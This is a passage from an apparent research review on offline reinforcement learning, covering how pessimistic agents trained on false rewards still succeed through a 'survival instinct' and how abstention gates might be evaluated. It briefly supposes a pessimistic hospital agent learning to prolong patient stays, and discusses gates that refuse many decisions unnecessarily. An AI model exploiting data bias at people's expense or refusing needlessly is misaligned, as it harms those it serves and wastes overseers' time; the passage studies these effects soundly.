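Caution can also make an agent look better at maximising reward than it is. Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms. Many of these agents were trained on the same false rewards as in the grid world, which were zeros, random numbers or the negated true rewards. On several Hopper and Walker datasets, agents trained on false rewards with the two provably pessimistic algorithms still learned to move well, and in a few cases they did better than agents trained on the true rewards.

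A pessimistic agent tries to stay in states from which the logged episodes continue, a tendency called a survival instinct. Hopper episodes end when the robot falls, and the longest logged episodes are usually those in which it moved well. An agent that only tries to stay within the logged data therefore learns to stay upright and, often, to move forward.

On HalfCheetah, every logged episode lasts 1,000 steps, however well the robot runs. Agents trained there with false rewards mostly did no better than agents that imitated the log. True rewards also mattered more on datasets collected from many different policies, because these contain both good and bad ways to keep an episode from ending. Broader data can therefore make an agent more sensitive to reward errors.

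The contrast resembles MOReL's results, which were best on Hopper and weakest on HalfCheetah. MOReL also has the survival instinct, but these experiments did not include it among their five algorithms. Training it on zero rewards would show how much of its return on Hopper comes from avoiding unfamiliar states. The instinct cannot explain all of MOReL's lead, because the methods MOReL beat also discourage unfamiliar actions.

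The study also helps explain an exception in NEUBAY's results. Ni and colleagues class the Hopper data from a random policy as low-quality, which should favour an agent without penalties, yet adding a penalty raised the score from 24.5 to 48.2. Li and colleagues found that longer episodes in this kind of data tend to have higher returns, so caution helps even though the logged policy was poor.

A designer can use the instinct by choosing what the log contains. Li and colleagues removed every transition that violated a safety limit and trained ordinary offline algorithms on the rest. The agents did about as well as the best specialised safety methods, except on tasks that involved moving in a circle, where they often broke the limit.

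The bias in a log may also work against the user. In hospital records, for example, the sickest patients often have the longest stays. If the training procedure treats discharge as the end of the data, a pessimistic agent could learn to prolong stays.

### Returns without refusals

None of these experiments lets a trained agent abstain. MOReL's gate operates only during planning. In the simulator, its policy acts in every state, including unfamiliar ones, and so do the other agents. The benchmark scores show how well uncertainty measures aid training, but they provide little evidence about abstention.

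Returns would be an incomplete measure even if the agents could refuse. Suppose one gate refuses 2% of decisions and another refuses 40%, and both lead to the same average return because competent physicians take over. The second gate requires twenty times as much of the physicians' time, but the return does not reflect this or show which refusals were necessary.

Researchers could use a simulator to measure the share of refusals that avoided a worse outcome. At each refusal, they could save the state, run the refused action many times, and then run the fallback from the same state. They could also count how often the gate allowed an action even though its prediction was badly wrong.

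Some studies provide partial evidence. The intensive-care study of Decision Points RL reported how often the agent deferred, but that method uses counts and distances instead of learned features, and nobody could check what the refused actions would have done. Ni and colleagues compared disagreement with prediction error in imagined HalfCheetah episodes and found a rank correlation of 0.80. Larger disagreement usually meant a larger error, but the correlation does not establish how many errors a particular threshold would catch.

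Zhang and colleagues report how often their detector was right, but only for two standard anomaly-detection datasets that involve no decisions. On KDDCUP, 98% of its alarms were correct and it found more than 99% of the anomalies. On Thyroid, it found 89% of the anomalies, but only 61% of its alarms were correct.

If a gate performed as it did on Thyroid, about 40% of its refusals would be unnecessary. That share also depends on how common unfamiliar cases are. With half as many anomalies for each normal case, about 56% of the same detector's alarms would be false. An agent's policy influences how often it meets unfamiliar cases, so researchers would have to measure the share again for each new policy.
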